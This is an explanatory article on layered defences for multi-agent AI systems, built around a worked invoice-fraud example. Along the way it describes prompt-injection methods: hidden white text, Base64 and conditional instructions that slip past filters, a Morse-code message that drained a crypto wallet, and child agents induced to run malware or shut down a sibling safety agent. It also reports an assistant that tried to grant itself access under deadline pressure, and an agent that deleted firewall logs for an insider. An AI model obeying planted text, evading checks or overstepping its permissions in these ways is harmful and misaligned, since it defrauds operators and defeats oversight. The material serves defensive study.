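# Layered security controls for multi-agent AI systems, including human escalation

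## Multi-agent systems and the reason for several layers of control

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI programs that exchange messages, share records and hand each other work. Companies build these systems to research questions, write software and run office processes such as purchasing. The agents use each other's output, so a mistake or an attack that enters through a weak agent can affect what a powerful one does. Layered security controls are separate checks that engineers place along that path, some carried out by ordinary software and some by people, so that if one check fails, another can still catch the problem.

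### Agents, tools and delegation

An agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The model itself only produces text. When that text is formatted as a request to another program, for instance to look up a supplier, ordinary software runs the request and returns the result to the model. These requests, known as tool calls, let the model send email, edit databases and move money.

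Larger jobs often go to several agents. An agent called the orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. In Anthropic's Research product, for example, a lead agent sends out specialised subagents to work in parallel. Delegation is when one agent gives another a task and some authority to carry it out. Agents may also share memory, a store that several of them read and write, and what they write there outlasts the conversation it came from.

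*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines such a system as having at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. The number of models does not matter, so five agents that run on the same model still count, and they share the same weaknesses.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter who asks an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only wrote something that the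 system later read.

Older software had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text from a web form could run as a database command. Engineers fixed it with parameterised queries, which make the database treat a user's text as data whatever it contains. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get such a fix. A model receives instructions and data as one stream and predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all of it. Filters and training can make a successful injection less likely, but the model still has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model can use any tool the model can use, and should limit the damage with safeguards that involve no LLM. These safeguards need an enforcement point, a place outside the model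 where software can allow, change, block or hold a message or action.

The damage an injection can do depends on what the fooled program is allowed to do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case. A compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It would also write debugging output to any file a user named. Someone named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart.

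A confused deputy is a trusted component that someone steers into using its permissions for a party who lacks them. Hardy's remedy was for the user to hand over the file and the permission to write to it as a single object, called a capability, so that the compiler never accidentally uses its own authority on the user's behalf. David C considers LLMs a harder case and calls them "inherently confusable".

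### A fraudulent invoice

Suppose a company pays its suppliers through five agents. The intake agent reads supplier emails and extracts the invoice details. The records agent maintains the supplier register, a shared memory that holds each supplier's contacts and bank account. The checking agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the register. The payment agent can instruct the bank. An orchestrator passes work among the other four, and a human finance officer approves large payments.

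A criminal has broken into the mailbox of a real supplier, and sends a $48,000 invoice for goods the company did order. White text on the white page asks for payment to a new bank account and for an update to the register first. No person sees it. Then:

1. The intake agent extracts the supplier, the order number, the amount and the "new bank details", and sends all four to the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator classes the new details as a routine change and delegates it to the records agent.
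3. The records agent, which has permission to edit the register, enters the new account.
4. The checking agent finds that the amount matches the order and that the account matches the register.
5. The finance officer gets a request with a known supplier, the expected amount and a clean check, and approves it.
6. The payment agent sends $48,000 to the account in the register, which belongs to the criminal.

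Each handover looks proper on its own: the right sender, a permitted action, a well-formed message. The theft is visible only if someone checks where the account number came from. Its sole source was an outside email, and the real supplier never asked for the change. The records agent is the main confused deputy here. The system lost the number's provenance, the record of where information came from and which agents have handled it, as early as the intake agent's first message. Yang and colleagues describe the same pattern in an attack known as control-flow hijacking, where outside text travels through honest agents to one that can run code or send email.

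David C relays a simple design rule: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The intake agent mostly follows this rule, because it can't edit the register or make payments. But here the rule restricts only the agent that reads the email, and the email's content then passes to agents with more privileges.

Each part of the fraud has happened in practice. In 2024 an Australian construction firm paid an AU$900,000 invoice sent from a supplier's genuine email address, after criminals had got into the supplier's system and changed the account details. The firm's bank recovered most of the money, according to ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026). Hidden text with payment instructions for agents is also on the open web. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a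 page disguised as software documentation that contained instructions for coding agents to buy a bogus $3 licence key. The security company Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 language models, and the agent made the payment when running on four of them.

An attack on two linked agents has also led to a loss of money. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records that in May 2026 an attacker sent a Morse code message over X to the chatbot Grok, and the trading bot Bankrbot then transferred tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok did little more than decode the message. The danger arose when the decoded text reached a bot that could move funds.

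The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that advice, the company probably should not have built its invoice system. The guidance also describes a scenario similar to the invoice fraud, in which other agents come to rely on a procurement agent that has more privileges than it needs. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and can then approve payments under that agent's identity. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

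### Where attackers start and what interaction adds

The hidden invoice text is only one way in. Yang and colleagues sort attackers by starting position:

- An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, as the author of the invoice does.
- A user-level attacker works through an authorised interface, like an employee who asks the system to change a supplier's bank account.
- A member attacker controls one or more of the agents, perhaps a checking agent from a dishonest vendor that passes every invoice.
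- An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the orchestrator, the message router, the supplier register or the monitoring itself.

An attacker's position makes some defences ineffective. For example, a perfect filter on incoming email does not stop someone who can write directly to the register. But position alone does not determine how much an attacker can do, because two attackers who each control an agent may differ in whether they can also rewrite shared memory.

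A theft in a multi-agent system is also not automatically a theft *because of* the multi-agent system. Some failures a single agent would have anyway, some get worse through interaction, and some exist only between agents. Yang and colleagues split the failures that exist only between agents in two, which gives four labels:

- An inherited failure stays largely the same without the other agents. The intake agent misreads $48,000 as $84,000.
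- An amplified failure could strike a single agent too, but interaction changes its likelihood, reach, persistence, privilege or impact. The false account stays in the register, so next month's invoice pays the criminal as well.
- A composition-induced failure appears only when agents or steps combine. One email carries a bare account number, another asks for payment to "the number already supplied", and neither does harm alone.
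- A structurally multi-agent failure concerns a property that only a group has. If two agents must approve every change of bank account, collusion between them defeats the rule.

To tell an inherited failure from an amplified one, researchers have to run the same attack on a single agent and compare the results. Only six of the 21 evaluations in the survey that studied either kind of failure did this. The other 15 show that an attack works in a multi-agent system, but not whether the interaction between agents contributed.

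The invoice fraud would probably also work on a single agent with access to the mailbox, the register and the bank, perhaps more easily, so dividing the work is not the mistake. Yang and colleagues accept that interaction between agents can lower risk as well as raise it. Dividing the work creates more places to put a check, but it also means that an outsider's text can become an internal message that nobody questions.

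The security non-profit OWASP (2025) worked with more than 100 contributors to list the ten most critical risks in agent systems. Two of them directly concern the links between agents, and *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) defines both. Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) means that an attacker can forge, alter or replay messages because the agents do not authenticate senders or protect message contents. An attacker might, for example, register a fake agent under a copied description. Cascading failures (ASI08) occur when a single fault spreads through linked agents. For example, a detection agent might mistake harmless traffic for an attack, causing the agents downstream to shut the network down.

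The invoice fraud belongs mostly under cascading failures. Every message in it is authentic, so signing them all would not have stopped the payment. The evidence for these two categories was thin at the launch. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, links named incidents to six of the ten risks, but to neither of these. The Grok theft happened five months later.

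### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several safeguards, so that it stays safe when some of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain it with the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only where the holes line up. If layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances. Ten layers that each fail one time in ten would then all fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so they are no safer than a single layer.

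Real systems fall somewhere between, and people seldom work out where. In the words of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Safety engineers have a simple way to start. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance *c* that a common cause defeats two barriers at once from the chances *q₁* and *q₂* that each fails by itself when no such cause is at work. The chance that both fail is then

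*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q₁* × *q₂*

If two barriers each fail 10% of the time on their own, and their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. A common cause that disables both barriers 2% of the time raises that rate to about 3%. Improving either barrier then helps little, because the common cause would still disable both.

In the invoice fraud, the common cause is the supplier register. The checking agent and the finance officer both rely on the same altered entry, so they are not independent layers, and a second checking agent that consults the register would add almost no protection. Calling the supplier on the number in the original contract would very likely expose the fraud, because the call does not depend on anything the criminal has altered.

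Layers that share a model can also fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when similar models write, defend and test software, flaws in their shared blind spot get past all three. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang (2026) tested this on checks that approve or block agents' actions, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. A set of fixed text-matching rules and an LLM judge together missed 1.3% of them, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two LLM judges together missed 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%.

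Part of that overlap may come from cases that are hard for any judge, and Chenglin Yang could not separate this from a shared flaw. The test also did not include an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that no rule matches, so the good result for mixed layers does not apply to adaptive attackers.

### Which control guards which step

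Blocking one step is not enough if another route leads to the same harm. A filter may catch the hidden text in the email, but a dishonest employee can still ask the system to change the account. The main controls are therefore at different points along the route to the payment.

| Control | What it does | Step of the invoice fraud it guards |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and limited permissions | Software confirms which agent is asking and what it may do for the task in hand. | The records agent's change to the bank account |
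| Input and output validation | Software inspects what enters and leaves each agent. | The intake agent's reading of the invoice and the fields it passes on |
| Message and memory verification | Software establishes who wrote a message or stored entry and where its content came from. | The account number's journey from the email into the register |
| Tests of independent evidence | Designers make sure that agents which agree have drawn on separate sources. | The checking agent's match between the account and the register |
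| Monitoring | Software looks across agents for patterns that no single message reveals. | The sequence of an outside email, a new account and a large payment |
| Escalation | Software holds an action, or raises an alert, so that a person decides what happens next. | The finance officer's approval |
| Containment and recovery | Operators cut off the compromised parts, then find and undo the effects. | The transfer itself, the false register entry and any later invoices that rely on it |

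## Agent identity and delegated permissions

In the invoice fraud, the records agent changed a supplier's bank account because another agent asked it to. Authentication establishes which agent is making such a request, and authorisation establishes whether that agent may do what it asks. Every message in the fraud was authentic, so most of the protection has to come from authorisation. But permissions are attached to identities, so a system must be able to tell its agents apart to give them different permissions.

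### Authenticating an agent

Authentication starts with a list of the agents that are supposed to exist. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises operators to keep a trusted registry that ties each agent to an authorised role, to compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and to deny access to any agent or key not listed in it. The invoice system's registry would have five entries, so a sixth agent named "payment agent 2" would be denied access.

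Each registered agent needs a way to prove its identity, usually a pair of mathematically linked keys. The agent keeps the private key secret and uses it to make digital signatures, which anyone with the public key can check. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer the other agents trust, that a given public key belongs to a given name.

A certificate issuer has to identify a program that has no credentials yet. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) addresses this problem for workloads, which are running programs. SPIRE, an implementation of SPIFFE, checks evidence about the program, such as the machine it runs on, before issuing a certificate that ties the program's key pair to a name, its SPIFFE ID. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) recommends these certificates for agents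 because they are short-lived and SPIFFE replaces them automatically.

A valid SPIFFE certificate shows that a request comes from the program the company registered as, say, its records agent. It contains no information about the person the agent is working for or the text the agent has just read. If a company runs all five agents inside one program, they may share a single certificate, which then can't be used to tell them apart.

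Two agents with certificates can authenticate each other through mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that protects most web traffic. Normally only the server proves its identity, and the client logs in afterwards with something like a token, which a thief can copy and reuse. In mutual TLS both sides prove who they are before either processes any message content:

1. The orchestrator opens a connection to the records agent, and the two agree on a fresh secret key for this conversation.
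2. They exchange certificates. Each checks that a trusted issuer signed the other's certificate, that it has not expired, and that the name is the expected one.
3. Each signs a record of this particular exchange with its private key. This proves that it holds the key and has not just copied someone else's certificate.
4. If every check passes, they encrypt their messages with the secret key, so an eavesdropper can neither read nor alter them.

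Mutual TLS authenticates only the two ends of a single connection. When the orchestrator forwards a message from the intake agent, the records agent can verify only that the orchestrator sent it, unless the intake agent signed the message.

Agents from different companies also need to learn one another's capabilities. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, its network address and the kinds of authentication it accepts. The publisher can sign the card. A valid signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, so an attacker can't change the address on a real agent's card and pass it off as the original. The signature doesn't guarantee that the description is true, because a dishonest vendor can sign a card that lists invoice checking as a skill for an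 agent that approves every invoice.

A useful agent can also earn a company's trust and permissions, then become malicious through an update, which Budzyn and colleagues call a rug pull. They suggest pinning the agent to a specific version or to a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its code, and approving each new version separately. They add that inspecting the code can't prove an agent safe, so operators still have to watch what it does.

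An operator will eventually have to withdraw an agent's identity. With short-lived certificates, the simplest method is to stop renewing them, so that new connections fail once the current ones expire. But if certificates last an hour, someone who steals a new one and its private key can still use it for most of that hour. An operator handling an incident will need the withdrawal to take effect immediately. Budzyn and colleagues note that this requires the agent at the other end to look up the identity's current status every time it validates a certificate.

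### From identity to permission

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product leader Vivek Vuppala describes a test of a company assistant that could file requests for access to data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Instead of filing a request as it was supposed to, the assistant tried to change the permissions directly. Nobody had attacked the assistant and its identity was not in doubt, but it had no authority to grant access.

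Many services manage delegated permissions with OAuth, a standard under which an authorisation server issues access tokens. A token is data that a program presents to a service, and its scopes define what the holder may do there. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes OAuth as the main way to authorise agents in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

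Token Exchange, an OAuth extension, allows a token to identify both a person and the agent acting for them. Suppose an accounts clerk asks the orchestrator to process an invoice. The orchestrator sends the clerk's token and its own to the authorisation server, which returns a new token that identifies the orchestrator as acting on the clerk's behalf. The supplier register can then check and log both identities.

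People often take the shortcut of giving an agent their own passwords, keys or login sessions. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, observes this across industries. Every log then records the agent's actions as the person's, so if something unauthorised happens, investigators can't establish whether the person or the agent was responsible.

Ordinary scopes also tend to be broad, such as "edit suppliers". Rich Authorization Requests, another extension, lets a program ask for one action on one resource, such as reading the bank details of supplier 118. Vuppala builds a workflow on this idea. Once an employee confirms what the assistant is about to submit, the system records the agent, the employee's account, the dashboard and the only permitted action, which is to submit one request for viewing access. That authority works once and expires if unused. A request for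 a different dashboard needs a new confirmation. The confirmation has to come from a person, because the record is worthless if the agent can approve its own requests.

The company has to decide what the employee may delegate, since neither extension settles this, and the application that holds the data has to enforce that decision. In Biometric Update's example, the assistant's own connection can only look up who has access. A separate service makes the changes, using credentials the assistant never receives, and takes the details from the approved record, not from the assistant. If the assistant again tries to grant access directly, the application rejects the request, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the model's own reasoning prompted it. Vuppala suggests testing this before launch by giving the assistant the same verified user and the same urgency, letting it try to grant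 access directly, and confirming that the user's permissions don't change.

### Delegation chains

When one agent delegates to another, it should pass on no more authority than it has. Let *P(a)* be the permissions that agent *a* holds for a task and *T(a)* the time they expire. If *a* delegates to *b*, then

*P(b)* ⊆ *P(a)* and *T(b)* ≤ *T(a)*

where ⊆ means "is a subset of". Because the rule applies at every step, no agent at the end of a chain can hold a permission that was missing at the start, however long the chain is.

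Suppose the clerk starts the check on the $48,000 invoice at 10:00, and the checking agent asks the records agent to look up the supplier.

| Delegation | Permissions passed on | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk to orchestrator | Read supplier 118's register entry; read the purchase order; request one payment of up to $48,000 to the registered account | 10:30 |
| Orchestrator to checking agent | Read supplier 118's register entry; read the purchase order | 10:15 |
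| Checking agent to records agent | Read supplier 118's register entry | 10:05 |

At 10:02 the records agent reads the entry, as it should. At 10:03, misled by the hidden text in the invoice, it tries to write the criminal's account number into the entry. The software in front of the register blocks the write because the records agent has permission only to read. Neither the checking agent nor the orchestrator could give it write permission, because the clerk never granted any. At 10:07 the records agent tries to read the entry again. The software blocks this too, because the agent's permission expired at 10:05, even though the orchestrator's lasts until 10:30.

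The authorisation server and the register both need to enforce the rule. The server compares each new token with the one it derives from, so it would refuse if the checking agent requested a token for the records agent that lasted until 10:20. The register then checks the token at every use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also wants a recorded chain of grants and a ban on agents changing their own privileges.

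All of this depends on the records agent using the task's permissions rather than its own. It maintains the register, so it probably has standing permission to edit any entry. If it can fall back on that permission when the register rejects the delegated one, it is a confused deputy again, much like Hardy's compiler.

Under the subset rule, an orchestrator can only delegate permissions it already holds, so it tends to accumulate those of the whole team. It also reads every agent's output, and together these make it a very attractive target. A company can reduce the problem by leaving the most dangerous permission with a separate service, as Vuppala does with payments, which the agents can request but not make.

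### Agents that create other agents

Some agents create, or spawn, new agents while they work. Nobody registers these child agents in advance, and their permissions depend on what the software copies from the parent. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines three open-source agent frameworks, focusing on a popular one, OpenClaw. A child agent in OpenClaw can start with its parent's entire chat history and tool settings, with the parent's login profiles as a fallback. By default, it can use every tool except those for managing sessions.

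The researchers kept most of OpenClaw's default settings but enabled command-line access. In one experiment, they told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever it saw the word "popcorn", then had it spawn a child agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. Nobody mentioned the file to the child, but it read the file out when the researchers sent it a phrase containing "popcorn". An attacker's instruction could reach every such descendant in the same way.

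In another experiment, the researchers told a child agent to run a malicious program disguised as an MP3 file and to set it to start automatically. The child's original task had nothing to do with running programs, but it complied. The framework did not intervene, and the program ran at the next login. A third experiment used two children of the same parent, one reporting the Bitcoin price and one tracking it. The reporter terminated the tracker when told to, although it had no authority over the other agent. An attacker could use this to shut down an agent that performs safety checks.

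The attacks also worked with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the weakness lies mainly in the framework. Cai and colleagues show that each attack is possible but do not report how often it succeeds. The other two frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, were harder to exploit. Their child agents start from a role-specific prompt, and the frameworks have no long-lived child sessions that could terminate a sibling. But neither framework formally limits tools by role, and Cai and colleagues attribute the greater resistance more to missing features than to deliberate security design.

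Their remedy is a registry outside the model. When a parent spawns a child, it registers the tools and powers that the child's role requires, and software checks every later action against that entry. Nobody can change the entry afterwards, and a parent can't grant what it does not hold. Writing *R(b)* for what the child's role allows, this tightens the subset rule to

*P(b)* ⊆ *P(a)* ∩ *R(b)*

so the child gets only permissions that its parent holds and its role needs. A history joker would have no command line, whatever its parent could do. A child could terminate only its own children. The guarantee follows from the design as long as every action really does pass through the check, but Cai and colleagues argue for it without measuring it, so the cost to legitimate work is unknown. A fixed list could be a real burden for an agent whose needs emerge only as it works. The NIST concept paper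 asks how to set minimum permissions in that situation and leaves the question open.

Limiting a child agent's permissions does not remove what it has already read. If someone finds a malicious instruction in the parent's memory and deletes it, a child spawned earlier still has a copy. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of revocations that each child consults before acting on anything it inherited. They would prefer the framework to make this check, since an agent might ignore the result.

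Spawning also complicates claims that a system is safe as long as the fraction of malicious agents stays below some limit, such as a third. Yang and colleagues point out that such claims depend on which agents count as members. If one compromised agent can spawn ten children that each get a vote, the attacker can raise that fraction during the task.

### Standards for delegation and NIST's project

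Long delegation chains still lack a settled standard. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, names Transaction Tokens as one candidate. This specification aims to carry authorisation details through a chain of people and agents so that authority shrinks with each delegation. The details matter as well as the scopes because, as Yang and colleagues observe, a chain of valid exchanges can still be unsafe if a handover loses the purpose or origin needed for a later check. For example, if a token permits a payment but has lost the invoice number, an agent could use it to pay for something else.

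NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) plans to demonstrate how companies can combine existing standards to identify and authorise agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, it asked the public basic questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue and revoke its keys. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the abstract of a conference session on that feedback, reports over 600 formal responses.

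*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026) sets out NIST's ten design principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

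The project is still at an early stage, and in November 2026 its official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and it reviews feedback on a rolling basis. It plans to produce a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratory from commercial technology. The concept paper left external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial work, so that work would not cover a supplier's own invoicing agent.

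### How these controls fail

Many failures come from old habits, such as using static API keys, which give anyone who has them access to a service until someone changes them. NIST warns that developers often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If all five invoice agents share one key, the company can't tell from the key which of them acted, and it can't cut one off without cutting off the rest. An OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key that the caller must prove it holds, so a copied token is useless by itself. It doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the agent and can use both the token and the key. In September 2026 NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

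Another mistake is to check a permission once, at start-up, and then reuse the result. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a customer-support agent with a third-party scheduling component that received broad access when the system started. Because the agent keeps relying on the stored decision, an attacker who compromises the component can use account functions that should need a new check each time, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance recommends checking every request with a central decision point. If that decision point goes down, a system that fails closed stops working, and one that fails open runs without permission checks.

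A permission can also remain valid after its task ends. Expiry times help, but whoever sets them has to guess how long the work will take. If the orchestrator finishes with the invoice at 10:12 without requesting payment because the check failed, but its permission lasts until 10:30, a malicious email it reads at 10:20 could still make it request a payment. The remedy is to limit the permission to that one invoice and revoke it as soon as the task ends.

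An agent can have the right identity and valid permissions and still do what an attacker wants. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, even though the insider is not in the IT group allowed to do so. Delegated permissions would probably prevent this, because the agent would have only the insider's permissions, which do not include deleting the logs.

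These controls would not prevent a better-planned version of the invoice fraud. Suppose the criminal's email persuades the clerk that the supplier has changed banks, and the clerk starts a task that permits one change to supplier 118's account number. The records agent authenticates correctly, presents a valid token and enters the criminal's account number. Limiting the permission to one exact account number would help only if the clerk got that number from a source other than the email.

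## Validating what enters and leaves each agent

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they don't establish whether the material it works from is genuine or harmless. For example, a records agent with permission to change one account number will enter whatever number it receives. Validation checks what an agent reads, what it passes on, and what it puts into a tool call.

### Why a filter at the edge is not enough

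Filters that check only the user's request and the system's final answer can miss text that enters through a tool. In the invoice system, the clerk types "process today's invoices", and the input filter rightly lets this through. The hidden text arrives later, when the intake agent opens the email with a tool, and then moves on in messages between agents, so the input filter never checks it.

Developers using OpenAI's toolkit for building agents can easily overlook that its input and output guardrails (checks on incoming and outgoing text) don't cover every agent. According to the toolkit's documentation, *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. To check every use of a tool, developers have to attach a guardrail to the tool itself, which runs before and after each call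 and can reject it. *Design principles*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls for validating user inputs, memory reads, tool traffic and messages between agents.

OpenAI lets developers run an input guardrail in parallel with the agent, which saves time but means the agent may start work before the check finishes. A check that guards a payment has to finish first, and the payment should be blocked if the check times out.

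A check also has to inspect the same text the model receives. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display but an agent receives with the rest of the page. The white text on the fraudulent invoice works the same way. A scanner that looks at an image of the page would miss it, but one that reads the extracted text might catch it.

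### Five checks and what gets past them

The simplest check is a fixed format with allowed values. Suppose the intake agent has to return a supplier number that exists in the register, an order number, an amount and a date, and software rejects anything else. The "new bank details" in the fraud then have no field to go in, so they never reach the orchestrator. The company would need a separate route for genuine changes of account. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) notes that a purely numeric field cannot contain an injected command. However, if hidden text makes the intake agent report $48,000 for a $4,800 invoice, the false amount is still in the correct format. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes this kind of attack separately, as malicious data injection, because the harmful material need not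 contain any instruction.

A length limit helps a little with fields that have to hold free text, such as a delivery note. An 80-character limit rejects a 600-word passage written to look like company policy, but it still accepts "Urgent: pay today, skip the order check".

A classifier is a model, often a small one, that estimates how likely a text is to be an injection. Software then blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A classifier would probably catch a sentence telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions. It might miss the same sentence in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, because it may be unable to decode the sentence even when the agent's larger model can.

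Even a better classifier cannot always tell from a document alone whether an instruction in it is an injection, because that can depend on what the user asked for. Chang and colleagues consider a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but an agent that obeys it when asked for a summary has fallen for an injection.

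Some defences check text indirectly, by giving the agent a test task with a known answer and seeing whether the text stops it from answering correctly. An attacker can evade this check by making an instruction conditional. For example, an instruction that applies "only if the user asks you to pay this invoice" has no effect during the test.

Software can also remove secrets from what an agent sends out. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues built one such filter, the Minimizer, for *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The Minimizer is an LLM that receives the user's task, a tool's description and the data the agent is about to send to that tool, and deletes any private information the tool doesn't need. If an agent followed hidden instructions to email the whole supplier register to the criminal, the Minimizer should remove the account numbers.

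Secrets can also leave without a tool call, in which case a filter on tool calls would miss them. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on a command-line assistant in which text in a spreadsheet cell made the model encode customer data in a control sequence, a string of characters that a terminal treats as a command. The macOS Terminal program acted on the sequence and sent out a network request containing the data.

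Finally, software can apply rules to the parameters of each tool call before it runs. For the payment tool, the rules might be that the amount matches the order, that the account matches the register, and that nobody has already paid the invoice. These rules stop a payment to the account number in the email if the register is unchanged. They don't stop the fraud described here, because the records agent had already changed the register. Rules that check only which tool an agent calls are weaker still, since the system is supposed to use the payment tool.

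ROPE, one of ten defences tested in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), applies a stricter rule. It accepts a sensitive value only if that value traces back to the user. This would block the criminal's account number, but only if the system still had a record of where the number came from.

### How filters perform in tests

Most of the measurements come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a test set that simulates settings such as an office workspace and Slack. It includes 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Researchers give an agent one of the tasks, plant an injection in the data it will read, and record whether it completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's goal.

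Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran this test with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Besides the Minimizer, they built a Sanitizer, an LLM that rewrites each tool result to remove suspected instructions before the agent reads it. They compared both with other defences, including two that do not filter text. The tool filter has a model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts, and CaMeL separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted data. CaMeL's figures come from its developers' own publication. Attack success is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent followed the injected instruction.

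| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Injection classifier | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.8% | 73.1% | 56.3% |
| Minimizer | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53.6% | 54.5% |

The classifier stopped most attacks, but it also halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent could finish. On τ-bench, a test set of longer conversational tasks, it stopped every attack but cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 52% to 7%. The Sanitizer also stopped every attack there, without reducing the share of tasks completed.

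On AgentDojo, the Sanitizer alone reduced attack success to zero, so adding the Minimizer could not measurably improve security. The Minimizer also lowered task completion by another 16 points because it sometimes deleted information a tool needed.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the Sanitizer missed 0.47% of attacks and had no false positives. The false-positive figure is a bit generous. The researchers examined nine tasks that the agent repeatedly failed with the Sanitizer in place, and in two the Sanitizer had removed text the task required. They attributed the other seven failures to the agent's own mistakes.

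The test sets also have faults. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection overwrites the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so the agent fails whether or not it obeys the attacker. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such faults, an undefended GPT-4o completed 72% of attacked tasks, up from 61%. (They used a different attack for this comparison, so neither figure matches the table.) Another test set, Agent Security Bench, forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counted any use of them as a successful attack. Attack success fell from over 70% to 9% once the agent could choose its own tools.

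The attacks also cover a narrow range. Chang and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine test sets by nine properties, such as whether an instruction is hidden, split up or conditional. Most of the sets concentrate on visible, plainly worded instructions that arrive in one piece and apply at once. Thirteen percent of the possible pairings of two properties appear in none of the nine sets.

Fixed attacks look even weaker against newer models. When Ma and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, it succeeded 0.3% of the time, so any filter tested on that model would get a near-perfect score even if it blocked nothing. Two classifiers, PIGuard and ProtectAI, still reduced the number of tasks completed when there was no attack by a quarter to a half on all five models, because they removed harmless content along with the injections. Adaptive attackers also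 do far better against filters than results on fixed test sets suggest.

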